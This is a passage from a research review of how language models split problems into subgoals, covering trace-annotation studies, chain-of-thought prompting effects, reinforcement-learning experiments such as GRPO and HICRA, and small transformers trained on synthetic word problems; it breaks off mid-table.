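Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces of mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, with two working independently on each trace. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was very high, at 0.89 for nodes and 0.92 for edges. However, the annotators all started from the same division into nodes. The scores also pool all the labels, so annotators could disagree often about a rare label such as *decompose* without lowering the scores much.

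Lee and colleagues then used Gemini models to annotate 1,260 traces, containing about 248,000 steps. They scored the models' annotations against the human ones using F1, which penalises both missed and spurious labels and has a maximum of 1. The best scores were 0.87 for nodes and 0.65 for edges. When a person instead corrected 30 of the automatic annotations, the edge score was 0.87, but the researchers acknowledge that it would probably have been lower if the person had started from scratch. The automatic graphs are therefore accurate enough to show broad patterns, but not to count uncommon edges precisely.

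Some results depend more than others on which model is the judge. On DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, Gemini and GPT-5.1 agreed closely on the share of mistaken steps that never fed into a final answer (89.3% and 89.7%) but differed on the share that led to a wrong answer (7.0% and 1.1%).

Wording can mislead a judge too. The annotation guide lists "First, I need to remember what Gibbs free energy change, ΔG, represents" as an example of a long-term direction or subgoal, but the sentence only introduces a definition. In answers to debate questions, "first" and "second" often just number the arguments. Even the heading "Final Answer:" counts as Planning. Similarly, the *decompose* label includes headings that only repeat an earlier plan. A stricter count would include a subgoal only if later steps carry it out and their result reaches the answer. In the desk trace, "Classroom desks:" would pass,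 because it leads to 24 and then to 40.

### Forward steps dominate

Across all the traces, Reasoning was the most common node and *infer* the most common edge. Models mainly write one inference after another. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, averaged 456 nodes on AIME 2024 problems, while Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary chat model, averaged 29 on debate questions. In both short and long traces, each node had between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming edges on average, so a step typically draws directly on only one or two others.

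The type of task affected the graphs more than the choice of model did. Mathematics produced long runs of inference, while debate questions produced one plan after another as the model listed its points. None of the patterns that best separated the tasks included *decompose* edges.

Lee and colleagues also counted 2,514 places, about two per trace, where a trace works through alternatives by making one assumption after another. This is decomposition when the answer needs every case, as in a proof that treats even and odd numbers separately, but it is closer to a search when the model tries options until one works. The researchers left analysis of the trees formed by planning edges to future work, so the study doesn't establish how often models split a sub-problem further.

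The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and three of them are reasoning models. The researchers compared how often different combinations of nodes and edges occurred, using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions. The two chat models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, differed by 0.083, while their reasoning counterparts, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, differed by only 0.010. Reasoning models seem to share a style of writing despite their different base models.

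Reasoning models made about 19 checks per trace in the middle of a solution and 6 after reaching an answer. About 80% of their mistaken steps did not lead to the final answer, often because the model had changed its approach or corrected itself. A subgoal count for the whole trace therefore mixes parts of the final solution with parts of failed attempts. Depth and branching are better measures of decomposition when researchers calculate them only from the steps that lead to the answer.

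These graphs show how a reader would connect the steps, which may not match how the model used them. To test this, Lee and colleagues hid one earlier step at a time from Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B and measured how much the predicted words of later steps changed. These scores did not predict the graphs' edges significantly better than a rule that linked each step to the steps just before it.

### Comparing models with people

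Categories such as subgoal setting come from research on human problem solving and may not mean the same thing in a model. In the largest comparison of human and model reasoning, *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), Li, Kargupta and colleagues defined 28 elements of reasoning and looked for them in 192,000 traces from 18 models. They also collected 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud about 30 problems that the models solved too.

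Their scheme divides decomposition among several elements. "Decomposition and integration" means dividing a problem and combining the partial solutions, "hierarchical organization" means nesting concepts inside others, and "goal management" means setting and adjusting goals. Backward chaining is a separate element. The opening line of the hierarchical desk trace could count as any of these. By contrast, Lee and colleagues treat backward chaining and *decompose* edges as equivalent, while Pardinas and colleagues label backward chaining and subgoal setting separately. Rates from the three studies are therefore not comparable, even where they use the same names for categories.

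Li and colleagues found nearly every element in the models' traces. The main differences were in when models used them and how they checked the results. Models most often began building a solution before they had described the problem, but when people or models succeeded, they first identified the relevant features and constraints. On the desk problem, the first approach would start with 3 × 8, while the second would first note that the bicycles don't matter because the question is about desks.

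The elements also predicted correct answers better in people than in models. People's failed attempts became incoherent, but models' usually stayed coherent. A neat list of subgoals is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning when a model writes it, and may reflect little more than the model's way of writing.

### How unprompted reasoning hides its own benefits

Subgoal counts describe how models reason once they start, but not how often they start unprompted. When Ariel and colleagues asked for only an answer, models still wrote out reasoning on harder mathematics and on logic and language tasks, as they did on GSM8K. The last column below is the product of the previous two and gives a rough estimate for all replies.

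| Benchmark | Long replies | Long replies containing a real step | Estimated share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43% | 63% | 27% |
| MATH-500 | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 32% | 44% | 14% |

The judge behind these figures agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. More recent and capable models can have a much stronger habit. Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model run with its reasoning mode off, replied at length to 76% of questions on both mathematics benchmarks. The judge found a reasoning step in all 80 of the long replies it checked. Size alone doesn't explain the habit. On GSM8K, 41% of replies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were long, as were 27% from an 8-billion-parameter one, but the largest Mistral model, with 675 billion parameters, gave no long replies.

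Models were also more likely to write long replies to questions that other models found hard. On the mathematics benchmarks, each 10-point increase in difficulty raised the odds of a long reply by about 11%. Writing at length is therefore at least partly a response to the problem, not just a fixed style.

Researchers usually measure the gain from chain of thought by subtracting a model's accuracy when asked for a direct answer from its accuracy when asked to reason. If the model writes out steps in both conditions, this difference understates the gain. Suppose a model gets 90% right with written steps and 50% right without them, but writes steps in three-quarters of the answers that were meant to be direct. It will get about 80% of those answers right, so the measured gain will be about 10 points instead of 40.

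Ariel and colleagues estimate the size of the distortion with

apparent gain ≈ (1 − w)(C − F)

where w is the share of long replies, C is accuracy with chain of thought, and F is accuracy when the researchers force a short answer. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, w was 79% and the gain over forced answers was 16.0 points. The formula predicts an apparent gain of 3.4 points, and the measured one was 2.7.

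In 16 of the 20 published comparisons reviewed, the model was free to reason in its direct answers. In about a fifth of model pairs, changing only how the direct answers were obtained reversed which model gained more from being told to think step by step. The formula failed on HotpotQA, a benchmark where answers are often long names and length is a poor sign of reasoning. In mathematics, though, a small gain from telling a strong model to think step by step may mean only that it was already doing so.

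### Imposing a structure

Researchers can also study default decomposition by supplying some structure and seeing whether the model does better. If it does, its usual approach could be improved.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Chain-of-Thought*, told models to alternate between an instruction, which states what to do next, and an execution, which does it. For a shopping problem, the model writes that it will find the cost of the apples, calculates it, writes that it will find the cost of the oranges, and so on. They tested 13 models on five mathematics benchmarks. Averaging their results across all the models gives:

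| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 32.4% |
| Reason step by step | 32.8% |
| Make a complete plan, then carry it out | 33.6% |
| Alternate instructions and executions, loose format | 37.4% |
| Alternate instructions and executions, strict format | 39.0% |

The strict format beat ordinary step-by-step prompting by 6.2 percentage points, and its traces were 13.9% shorter. The first two rows are nearly equal, probably because many of these models reason whether or not they are prompted to, as Huang and colleagues suggest. The third row matters more for decomposition because asking for a full plan in advance is the most direct request to split the problem, and it added less than a point.

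Despite its name, the method doesn't require a hierarchy. The instructions don't have to be split into smaller ones, so the result is a list of announced subgoals rather than a tree.

The strict format may also have raised accuracy just by shortening traces that would otherwise have been cut off before they reached an answer, as any prompt that shortened them would. Qwen3-14B solved only 3.3% of the AIME 2024 problems with the step-by-step prompt, but it solved 68.0% of the AIME 2025 problems in Pardinas and colleagues' tests, using 16,900 tokens on average with a limit of about 32,000. Such a large gap suggests that many traces in the prompting study were cut off. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model built for long reasoning scored zero on AIME 2024 with the step-by-step prompt, while a version without a reasoning mode scored 26.7%. The version without a reasoning mode gained only 2.6 points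 on average from the strict format, and its traces hardly got shorter.

Huang and colleagues also report that replies that followed the format exactly were 100% accurate on two benchmarks. But a reply counted as following the format only if it included a final answer, so this comparison leaves out unfinished traces and probably favours easier problems.

*Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it changes the problem statement while keeping the same step-by-step prompt. One type of rewrite added subgoals without giving their answers. For the desk problem, the subgoals might be to find the number of desks in the classrooms, then the number in the library, and then the total. The solver still has to do every calculation, but it no longer has to work out how to split the problem.

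They tested eight models on 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and code. Adding subgoals raised average accuracy from 56.0% to 60.5%, but the effect varied widely:

| Model | Original statement | With subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.7% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Flash | 58.4% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 62.8% | 64.0% |
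| GPT-5-mini | 63.4% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.6% | 60.9% |

GPT-4o-mini accounts for more than half of the average gain. The other seven models gained 2.4 points on average, and the three that started with the highest accuracy gained nothing overall. Luck from a second attempt does not alone explain GPT-4o-mini's improvement, because it reached only 54.8% when given six tries at the original statement and credited if any of them succeeded.

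Adding subgoals also made some problems harder, which the averages don't show. At least one of the two statements, original or rewritten, led to a correct answer on 68.2% of problems. This implies that adding subgoals changed the answer from wrong to right on about 12% of problems and from right to wrong on about 8%. The subgoals helped most on tasks that involved searching for something or choosing among categories. Zhang and colleagues also report a much larger improvement of 27.6 points, but they got it by choosing the best of several kinds of rewrite for each problem after seeing which ones worked.

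These results suggest that the weaker models struggle partly because they don't reliably find a useful split, even though they can solve the resulting sub-problems. Some of the gain may come from clearer wording, since a rewrite changes more than the list of subgoals. For the stronger models, a supplied split was on average no better than their default approach. They may already split these problems well, or the supplied subgoals may interfere with a different approach that works just as well.

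Stronger models seem to have more to gain when the problem is unclear. Li and colleagues gave models an outline of the reasoning found in successful traces. For a dilemma, the outline was to identify the conflicting values, list possible resolutions, and follow the consequences of each. The strongest models improved by 9.7 points on loosely defined problems and by 18.8 points on dilemmas, while weaker models did worse. Evidently, only the strongest models could make use of a better structure than the one they used by default.

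## Training experiments: where the habit of splitting comes from

Models of similar size differ widely in how often they write out steps unprompted, so the habit probably depends on training. A model could learn it in pretraining, from text in which people work through problems, or later, from worked traces that developers train it on. Reinforcement learning could also strengthen it, because attempts that split the problem succeed more often. Researchers can change one of these stages and hold the others fixed, which gives better evidence about causes than counting subgoals in finished traces.

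### Learning a subject in overlapping pieces

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) proposes that stepwise reasoning helps because training text has local structure, meaning that things that influence each other tend to appear together in small, overlapping groups. In the paper's example, an encyclopedia's page on France names the capital but seldom describes the capital's climate, which is on the page about Paris. A model that has read both pages may do badly if it has to give the climate of France's capital immediately. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can rely on two associations it has seen many times.

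Suppose A and C never appear together in training, but each appears with B, and A affects C only through B. A model can then connect them with

P(C|A) = Σ P(C|B) × P(B|A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Prystawski and colleagues prove that this route is more accurate for a chain of variables when the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. In their idealised setting, the model's direct estimate for a pair it has never seen together is a uniform guess, and its estimate for a neighbouring pair lies between the truth and a uniform guess.

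For example, let A, B and C each be 0 or 1. Suppose B matches A with probability 0.9, and C matches B with probability 0.9. If A is 1, the true probability that C is 1 is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The direct estimate is 0.5. A model that has learned each link as 0.8 instead of 0.9 gets 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 by going through B.

To test the idea on more complicated structures, they built ten networks of 100 yes-or-no variables with random links. For each network, they trained a ten-layer transformer from scratch on a million short lists of variables and values, such as "X42=1". Each list covered one variable and its near neighbours, with a few missing at random. They also chose 25 strongly related pairs of variables and made sure no list contained both members of a pair. They then gave the model the value of one member and compared its prediction for the other with the true probability.

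The models predicted these pairs more accurately when they first wrote out intermediate variables of their own choice than when they answered immediately. They did about as well as when the researchers supplied the ideal intermediate variables, while irrelevant ones didn't help. The advantage depended on the training data:

| Variables in each training list | Did writing intermediate variables help? |
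|---|---|
| Neighbours in the network | Yes |
| Neighbours in a different network, so mostly unrelated | No |
| Nearly all of them | Hardly at all |

When the variables in each list were unrelated, the models had no reliable links to chain together, so they mostly predicted how often the target was 1 overall. Steps were unnecessary for pairs that had appeared together in training, because direct predictions were already almost perfect. A model that trained on local data and wrote steps needed less than a third as much training to match the accuracy of a model that saw nearly complete lists, including the 25 pairs, and predicted those pairs directly.

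Local data also improved the choice of steps. In 70% of cases, the intermediate variables accounted for all the influence of the known variable on the target, compared with 34% when the lists grouped unrelated variables. But every training list named a target at the start and put it last, so the models learned from the format to write other variables first. The experiment therefore explains why steps help and why a model might choose relevant ones, but not why it writes any. The steps also form a chain, from A to C through B, with no sub-problems that split further.

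### What a reward for the right answer can teach

In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the model attempts a problem several times and each attempt earns a reward R, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In its simplest form, an attempt's advantage is

A = R − mean(R)

where the mean is over all attempts at that problem. If one of four attempts is correct, it has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. Training makes every token of the correct attempt more likely and every token of the others less likely. Nothing rewards splitting the problem as such, but splitting becomes more common if attempts that include it succeed more often.

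Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, describe the effect of such an update as a reweighting of what the model already does:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(A/β)

where β controls the size of the change. As an illustration, suppose that splitting a problem leads to the right answer 80% of the time and answering directly 20% of the time. With β = 0.5, each update multiplies the odds of splitting by e^(0.6/0.5), or about 3.3. A model that splits 10% of problems would split 27% after one update, 55% after two and 80% after three. A model that never splits problems would not start, because the formula multiplies zero.

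Real training is harder because it depends on a few sampled attempts. If all four attempts are wrong, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A group of four contains at least one success 59% of the time when one attempt in five is correct, but only 0.4% of the time when one in 1,000 is correct.

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found many such problems. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Base still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions, and training on eight times as many questions barely raised its peak accuracy. When the researchers gave the model GPT-4o's step-by-step critiques of its failed answers, it solved 55% of those questions. The critiques could include the correct approach, so some of that success is due to GPT-4o. When given just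 the correct final answer, the model produced a valid solution for only 7%.

Their theoretical analysis suggests why rewarding only the final answer works so poorly. If a solution has L steps with S options each, and a wrong answer doesn't show where the mistake occurred, the model may have to try on the order of S^L combinations. Feedback that identifies the first mistake reduces this to about S × L. With six steps and ten options each, that is 60 instead of a million. The analysis leaves out a pretrained model's existing preferences among the options, which make learning from final answers feasible.

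### Giving a model the habits in advance

If the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what a model already tends to write, two models with different tendencies should respond differently to the same training. Gandhi and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

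Researchers trained two base models (models that have had only pretraining), Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way for 250 steps. Both started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already used subgoal setting, backward chaining, verification and backtracking more often than Llama-3.2-3B, and even more often than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

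A difference between two models could have many causes, so Gandhi and colleagues next changed Llama's habits directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that showed chosen behaviours, trained Llama briefly on 1,000 of these solutions, and then repeated the reinforcement learning.

| Example solutions given to Llama | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Backtracking, alone or with other behaviours | Large improvement, up to or beyond Qwen's level |
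| All four behaviours, but only wrong answers | As good as with correct answers |
| No reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length | About 30–35% |

The filler condition rules out answer length alone as the explanation. The wrong-answer result is more surprising, because those examples couldn't have taught Llama how to solve the puzzles they contained. But they did show it how to try an option, notice a failure and try another, and reinforcement learning could then select the attempts in which this worked.

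This is strong evidence that a model's initial habits affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence about decomposition. All the behavioural datasets included backtracking, so none tested subgoal setting on its own. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted only when the examples combined it with backtracking and no other behaviour.

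The game may explain much of this. Gandhi and colleagues used puzzles with three or four numbers, which take at most three operations to solve. Trying combinations and checking the result is a sensible approach to such a small problem, and announcing subgoals adds little. A model can also stop writing out a procedure that it still follows. Late in training, for example, Qwen stopped stating that a result was too high and tried one combination after another until it found the right one.

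On other tasks, reinforcement learning seems to favour subgoals. In Pardinas and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics, the share of steps that set subgoals nearly tripled. Zhang and colleagues examined correct answers to mathematics and science problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Base could solve only after reinforcement learning. Subgoal setting and summaries of progress appeared in more of these answers than verification or backtracking did. They call the share of correct answers that contain a behaviour its "contribution" to success, but if nearly every answer starts with a plan, planning will score highly whether or not it helps.

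### Changing the pretraining text

Example Countdown solutions might teach habits that only work in Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also changed the general mathematical text that Llama learned from. They first used Qwen-2.5-32B to search 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical web pages for the four behaviours. Even there, backtracking and verification were uncommon, probably because people tend to leave false starts out of the solutions they publish.

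The researchers then selected a set of documents that displayed the behaviours and a control set that hardly displayed them. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions followed by thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each set. Llama matched Qwen's improvement in reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the first set, but improved only a little after further pretraining on the control set.

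Since both sets had the same format and length, the difference comes from how the text presents reasoning. But the instructions for rewriting the first set asked for the four behaviours, so Llama was partly imitating a larger Qwen model's version of them. The set also combined all four, so the result doesn't show that exposure to subgoals alone would have had the same effect. It also doesn't test Prystawski and colleagues' explanation, which is about which facts appear together in the text, not the style of reasoning.

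### Planning phrases and routine calculation

Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning produces a hierarchy, in which a model first becomes reliable at routine steps and then gets better at planning. To test this, they had to separate planning from everything else in a trace.

The researchers began with short phrases from a large collection of correct solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. Phrases that guide reasoning should turn up in many solutions, unlike a phrase about a particular triangle, so they counted how many solutions contained each group and kept the most common 20%. They labeled the tokens in these phrases planning tokens and all others execution tokens. The final list includes "let's break this down" and "the first step is", but also "so", "but", "now" and "okay".

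They followed the two types of token through training with several measures:

- Perplexity measures how surprising the model finds the tokens in a text. It is lower when the model is more confident.
- Token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token. It is low when one continuation is much more likely than the others.
- Semantic entropy measures the variety of planning phrases. If p is each phrase's share of the total, it equals −Σ p log₂ p. Two equally common phrases give 1 bit, and eight give 3 bits.

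In the first phase, the perplexity of execution tokens fell sharply and then levelled off. In the second, semantic entropy rose while the variety of calculations following each planning phrase stayed about the same. Traces became longer and accuracy kept improving. Ordinary token entropy often fell or stayed flat during this period because execution tokens far outnumber planning tokens, so someone tracking only that measure might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped exploring.

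Not every model went through both phases. The first was brief or absent in stronger models such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Llama-3.1-8B-Base became more confident in routine steps but never moved on to a wider range of plans, and its performance stalled and then declined. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces varied its planning phrases from the start.

The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the mistakes in failed attempts. Planning mistakes fell more than other mistakes in every model shown, which supports their account of the second phase. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, however, other mistakes didn't fall, even though the first phase is supposed to make routine steps more reliable. Wang and colleagues suggest that attempts with a bad plan fail even when the calculations improve, so failed attempts would not show the improvement.

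### Rewarding the planning phrases

If planning is what limits performance, training could concentrate on it. Wang and colleagues' algorithm, HICRA, modifies GRPO by giving each planning token the advantage

A + 0.2 × |A|

and leaving execution tokens unchanged. In the earlier example with one correct attempt out of four, the advantage of planning tokens rises from 0.75 to 0.90 in the correct attempt and from −0.25 to −0.20 in the others. Planning phrases therefore get extra credit for success and less blame for failure.

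Averaging the results on their six mathematics benchmarks gives:

| Model | Before | GRPO | HICRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3% | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, without its thinking mode | 45.8% | 65.9% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 29.4% | 44.6% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 27.4% | 38.5% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.8% | 22.5% | 23.0% |

HICRA scores 2 to 4 points higher than GRPO on the Qwen models but barely improves on it on Llama. The researchers attribute the small gain on Llama to the model's unreliable routine steps. The Qwen2.5-7B comparison needs some caution because four of HICRA's six scores are identical to those listed for another system, Open-Reasoner-Zero.

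The gains are evidence that focusing training on planning phrases helps, but the reason is less certain. Under GRPO, the advantages within a group add up to zero. In the example, however, HICRA's advantages for planning tokens add up to 0.90 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.30, so the algorithm encourages planning phrases even when they make no difference to success. The researchers showed that encouraging variety in all tokens is worse than plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, but a closer comparison would give the same bonus to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens.

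A more basic problem with calling this a reasoning hierarchy is that the two types of token, like a list of step labels, don't show whether one plan is part of another. In the hierarchical desk trace, the only planning tokens would be the two instances of "so", which introduce the results 24 and 16. The opening sentence, which splits the total into classroom desks and library desks, contains none of the listed planning phrases. A flat trace with "so" before every result would have more planning tokens than a trace that sets out several levels of subgoals. Wang and colleagues' results concern the different roles of two kinds of language, and don't show whether reinforcement learning makes models split sub-problems further.

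### A planning rhythm in attention

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, looked for planning without relying on particular phrases. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which weights earlier tokens differently. The researchers sorted the heads of Qwen3-4B-Base by how far back they attended on average while the model answered GSM8K problems, and compared the 30% with the shortest average distance to the 30% with the longest.

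They calculated two scores for each token in an answer. The first is how far back the local heads attend from that token, up to a fixed limit. This distance is short in the middle of a familiar phrase but jumps when a new phrase begins, as if choosing what comes next required earlier context. The second is how much attention the token receives from later tokens in the far-reaching heads. A few tokens, often definitions or intermediate results, keep receiving attention long after the model has written them. The researchers call these anchors, and they found that anchors often occur at or just after a jump in the first score. On the desk problem, "Library desks" might begin a phrase with such a jump, and 24 would be a likely anchor because the final addition uses it.

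To test whether anchors matter, they replaced single tokens with other likely candidates and let the model continue. In 87% of trials on 70 mathematics problems, replacing a token that received a lot of later attention changed the rest of the answer more than replacing one that received little. They measured the change by word overlap, so an altered number carried through several lines would count, just as a change of plan would. The pattern recurs along a sequence but, like Wang and colleagues' two types of token, doesn't reveal any nesting.

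Li, Dong and colleagues then gave the tokens they had identified more credit in reinforcement learning, as in HICRA. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* reports higher accuracy on difficult mathematics problems in several model families, with negligible extra computation. The two methods select tokens in quite different ways and both seem to improve training, so the benefit may come from focusing on influential tokens in general rather than from planning in particular. The rhythm was already present in a base model, before any reinforcement learning.

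### Creating the skill or selecting it

That last result is relevant to a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning "sharpens" a model, making good solutions it could already produce more likely, or lets it discover solutions it couldn't produce before. A common test is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. If it eventually solves the same problems as the trained model, training probably only made success more frequent.

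Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used a more direct test. They tried to make a base model reason like its trained counterpart without changing its weights:

1. They sorted the trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step, according to patterns in its hidden states.
2. For each category, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its hidden states.
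3. The base model then wrote an answer while the trained model read along. Where the two disagreed about the next token, the trained model's hidden state determined which vector to add.

If the base model can already carry out the steps and lacks only a sense of when to use them, this help should close most of the gap. The table shows accuracy for three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B:

| Reasoning model and training | Benchmark | Base model | With added vectors | Reasoning model |
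|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (reinforcement learning) | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| | MATH-500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| R1-Distill (imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces) | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| | MATH-500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| QwQ (imitation, then reinforcement learning) | GSM8K | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% |
| | MATH-500 | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% |

For models trained only with reinforcement learning, the vectors closed an average of 76% of the gap across four model sizes and three benchmarks. For models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, though the average over all three benchmarks is about 8%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, whereas imitation can add new ones.

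Their control tests support part of this conclusion. Adding the vector for a randomly chosen category closed only 20 to 28% of the gap, and random vectors made the base model worse. The vectors also affected few tokens (about 5 to 12% in the models trained only with reinforcement learning), so they didn't simply determine the answers.

However, the results behind the 76% average varied widely between benchmarks. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, the vectors closed only about half of the gap on the two sets of harder mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning may have added something there that a few vectors can't reproduce. Part of the gap on GSM8K may have little to do with reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored slightly lower than the 7-billion one, which suggests that it sometimes failed to produce a usable answer to questions it could solve. The researchers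 also acknowledge that the low figures for imitation may partly reflect a failure to find the right vectors.

### Learning which way to split

A model can know every step and still fail to combine them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, where any solution can be drawn as a tree. In (2 × 9) + (8 ÷ 4), for example, the addition joins the results of two smaller calculations. The usual way of generating puzzles produces far more simple sums than divisions, so the researchers grouped solutions by structure and made all the groups about equally common in training.

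Training Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers also improved their performance on longer puzzles. With 32 attempts at each puzzle, the models solved 68 to 75% of those with five numbers and 41 to 45% of those with six.

In another experiment, Park and colleagues removed every puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C from the training data, including its four-number extensions. The base model could write expressions of this form but very rarely did so for puzzles that needed them, even when given 512 times as many attempts as in training. After reinforcement learning on the remaining patterns, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use the missing pattern correctly, first with three numbers and then with four.

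Both sides of the dispute can find support in this result, and Park and colleagues regard their findings as compatible with both views. The model already had the operations and could write the form, which fits the sharpening view. But it also learned to recognise when a puzzle needed a combination that was absent from its training puzzles, which is more than repeating rewarded solutions.

They also found that some splits are harder to learn than others. On four-number puzzles, the models did best when the last operation combined the results from two pairs of numbers, and worse when it combined a single number with the result from the other three, especially if the single number came first. For example, the solution to a puzzle with 1, 3, 4 and 6 and a target of 24 is 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4). To write it from left to right, a model must choose to divide 6 before it has written out the divisor.

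The table shows how often the expressions were correct when they had each form and the last operation was a division:

| Numbers before and after the last division | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 88% | 91% |
| 3 and 1 | 77% | 83% |
| 1 and 3 | 61% | 80% |

The disadvantage of putting the single number first was much smaller in the larger model, and it disappeared when the last operation was a subtraction. Part of the advantage of an even split comes from depth, since it takes two levels of operations and the others take three. When the researchers trained a model on worked solutions instead, it learned the patterns in a different order, so the difficulty doesn't come from the puzzles alone.

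A similar preference may exist in more realistic tasks. Park and colleagues examined Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. They looked at proofs that divide a goal into exactly two parts. In the examples the model had learned from before reinforcement learning, 51% of these proofs divided the work about evenly and 35% left most of it to the second part. In the model's own proofs of the same theorems after reinforcement learning, the figures were 56% and 29%. The researchers used the earlier examples as a stand-in for the model's behaviour just before reinforcement learning because that version wasn't available.

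Of these training studies, this one comes closest to measuring hierarchical decomposition, because its trees have several levels. But the Countdown trees describe the expression a model gives as its final answer, and a model could find 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4) by trying dozens of combinations in its trace without ever setting a subgoal.

### How far the results extend

Nearly all of the successful reinforcement learning described here trained Qwen models of at most 32 billion parameters on mathematics and puzzles. In experiments by Gandhi and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, Llama benefited much less unless it first learned from suitable examples or text. Some results may therefore depend as much on Qwen's pretraining as on reinforcement learning. Much larger models produce useful attempts more often, so their training has more to select from. Training on programming or research tasks may also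 reward subgoals that a three-step puzzle doesn't need.

Most of these experiments also use the text a model writes both to measure success and to compute the reward. A trace that states subgoals can therefore receive full credit whether or not the network uses their results.

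## Small networks: decomposition learned from scratch

When a commercial language model solves a word problem step by step, outsiders can't tell how many similar solutions it saw in training, and they need human or model judges to work out which steps depend on which. Researchers can avoid both difficulties by training a small transformer from scratch on problems that a program generates. They control what the training solutions show, the program records the true dependency graph of every problem, and the network is small enough for them to examine its internals in detail.

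### Word problems with a known graph

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that generates iGSM, a set of problems in the style of GSM8K. Each problem states how many things of one kind belong to each thing of another kind, such as backpacks in a classroom. The sentences come in random order, and some are irrelevant to the question. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts.

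Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, give a small example. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine) and as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. A salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. An estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have? The solution has five steps:

1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
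3. Glands per manatee: 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which is 16 modulo 23.
5. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which is 14 modulo 23.

The walruses are irrelevant, like the bicycles in the desk problem. Step 4 computes a quantity that no sentence in the problem mentions, so a solver has to infer it from the fact that ilea and glands are both organs.

The training solutions contain only necessary steps, and each step comes after the ones it depends on. They don't contain any planning, such as a note that the answer requires the number of organs per manatee, which in turn requires the number of glands.

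Ye and colleagues trained 12-layer networks the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. A network trained on problems with up to 21 operations solved 99.5% of new problems of that length and 84.3% of problems with 32 operations. Memorised solution templates can't explain this, because the test problems used different ones from the training problems. The solutions also contained almost no unnecessary steps, which requires some way of telling which quantities matter, so Ye and colleagues looked for one in the hidden states.

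### Six properties in the hidden states

They trained probes for six properties. The examples describe the marsh problem just after step 1.

| Property | What the probe predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
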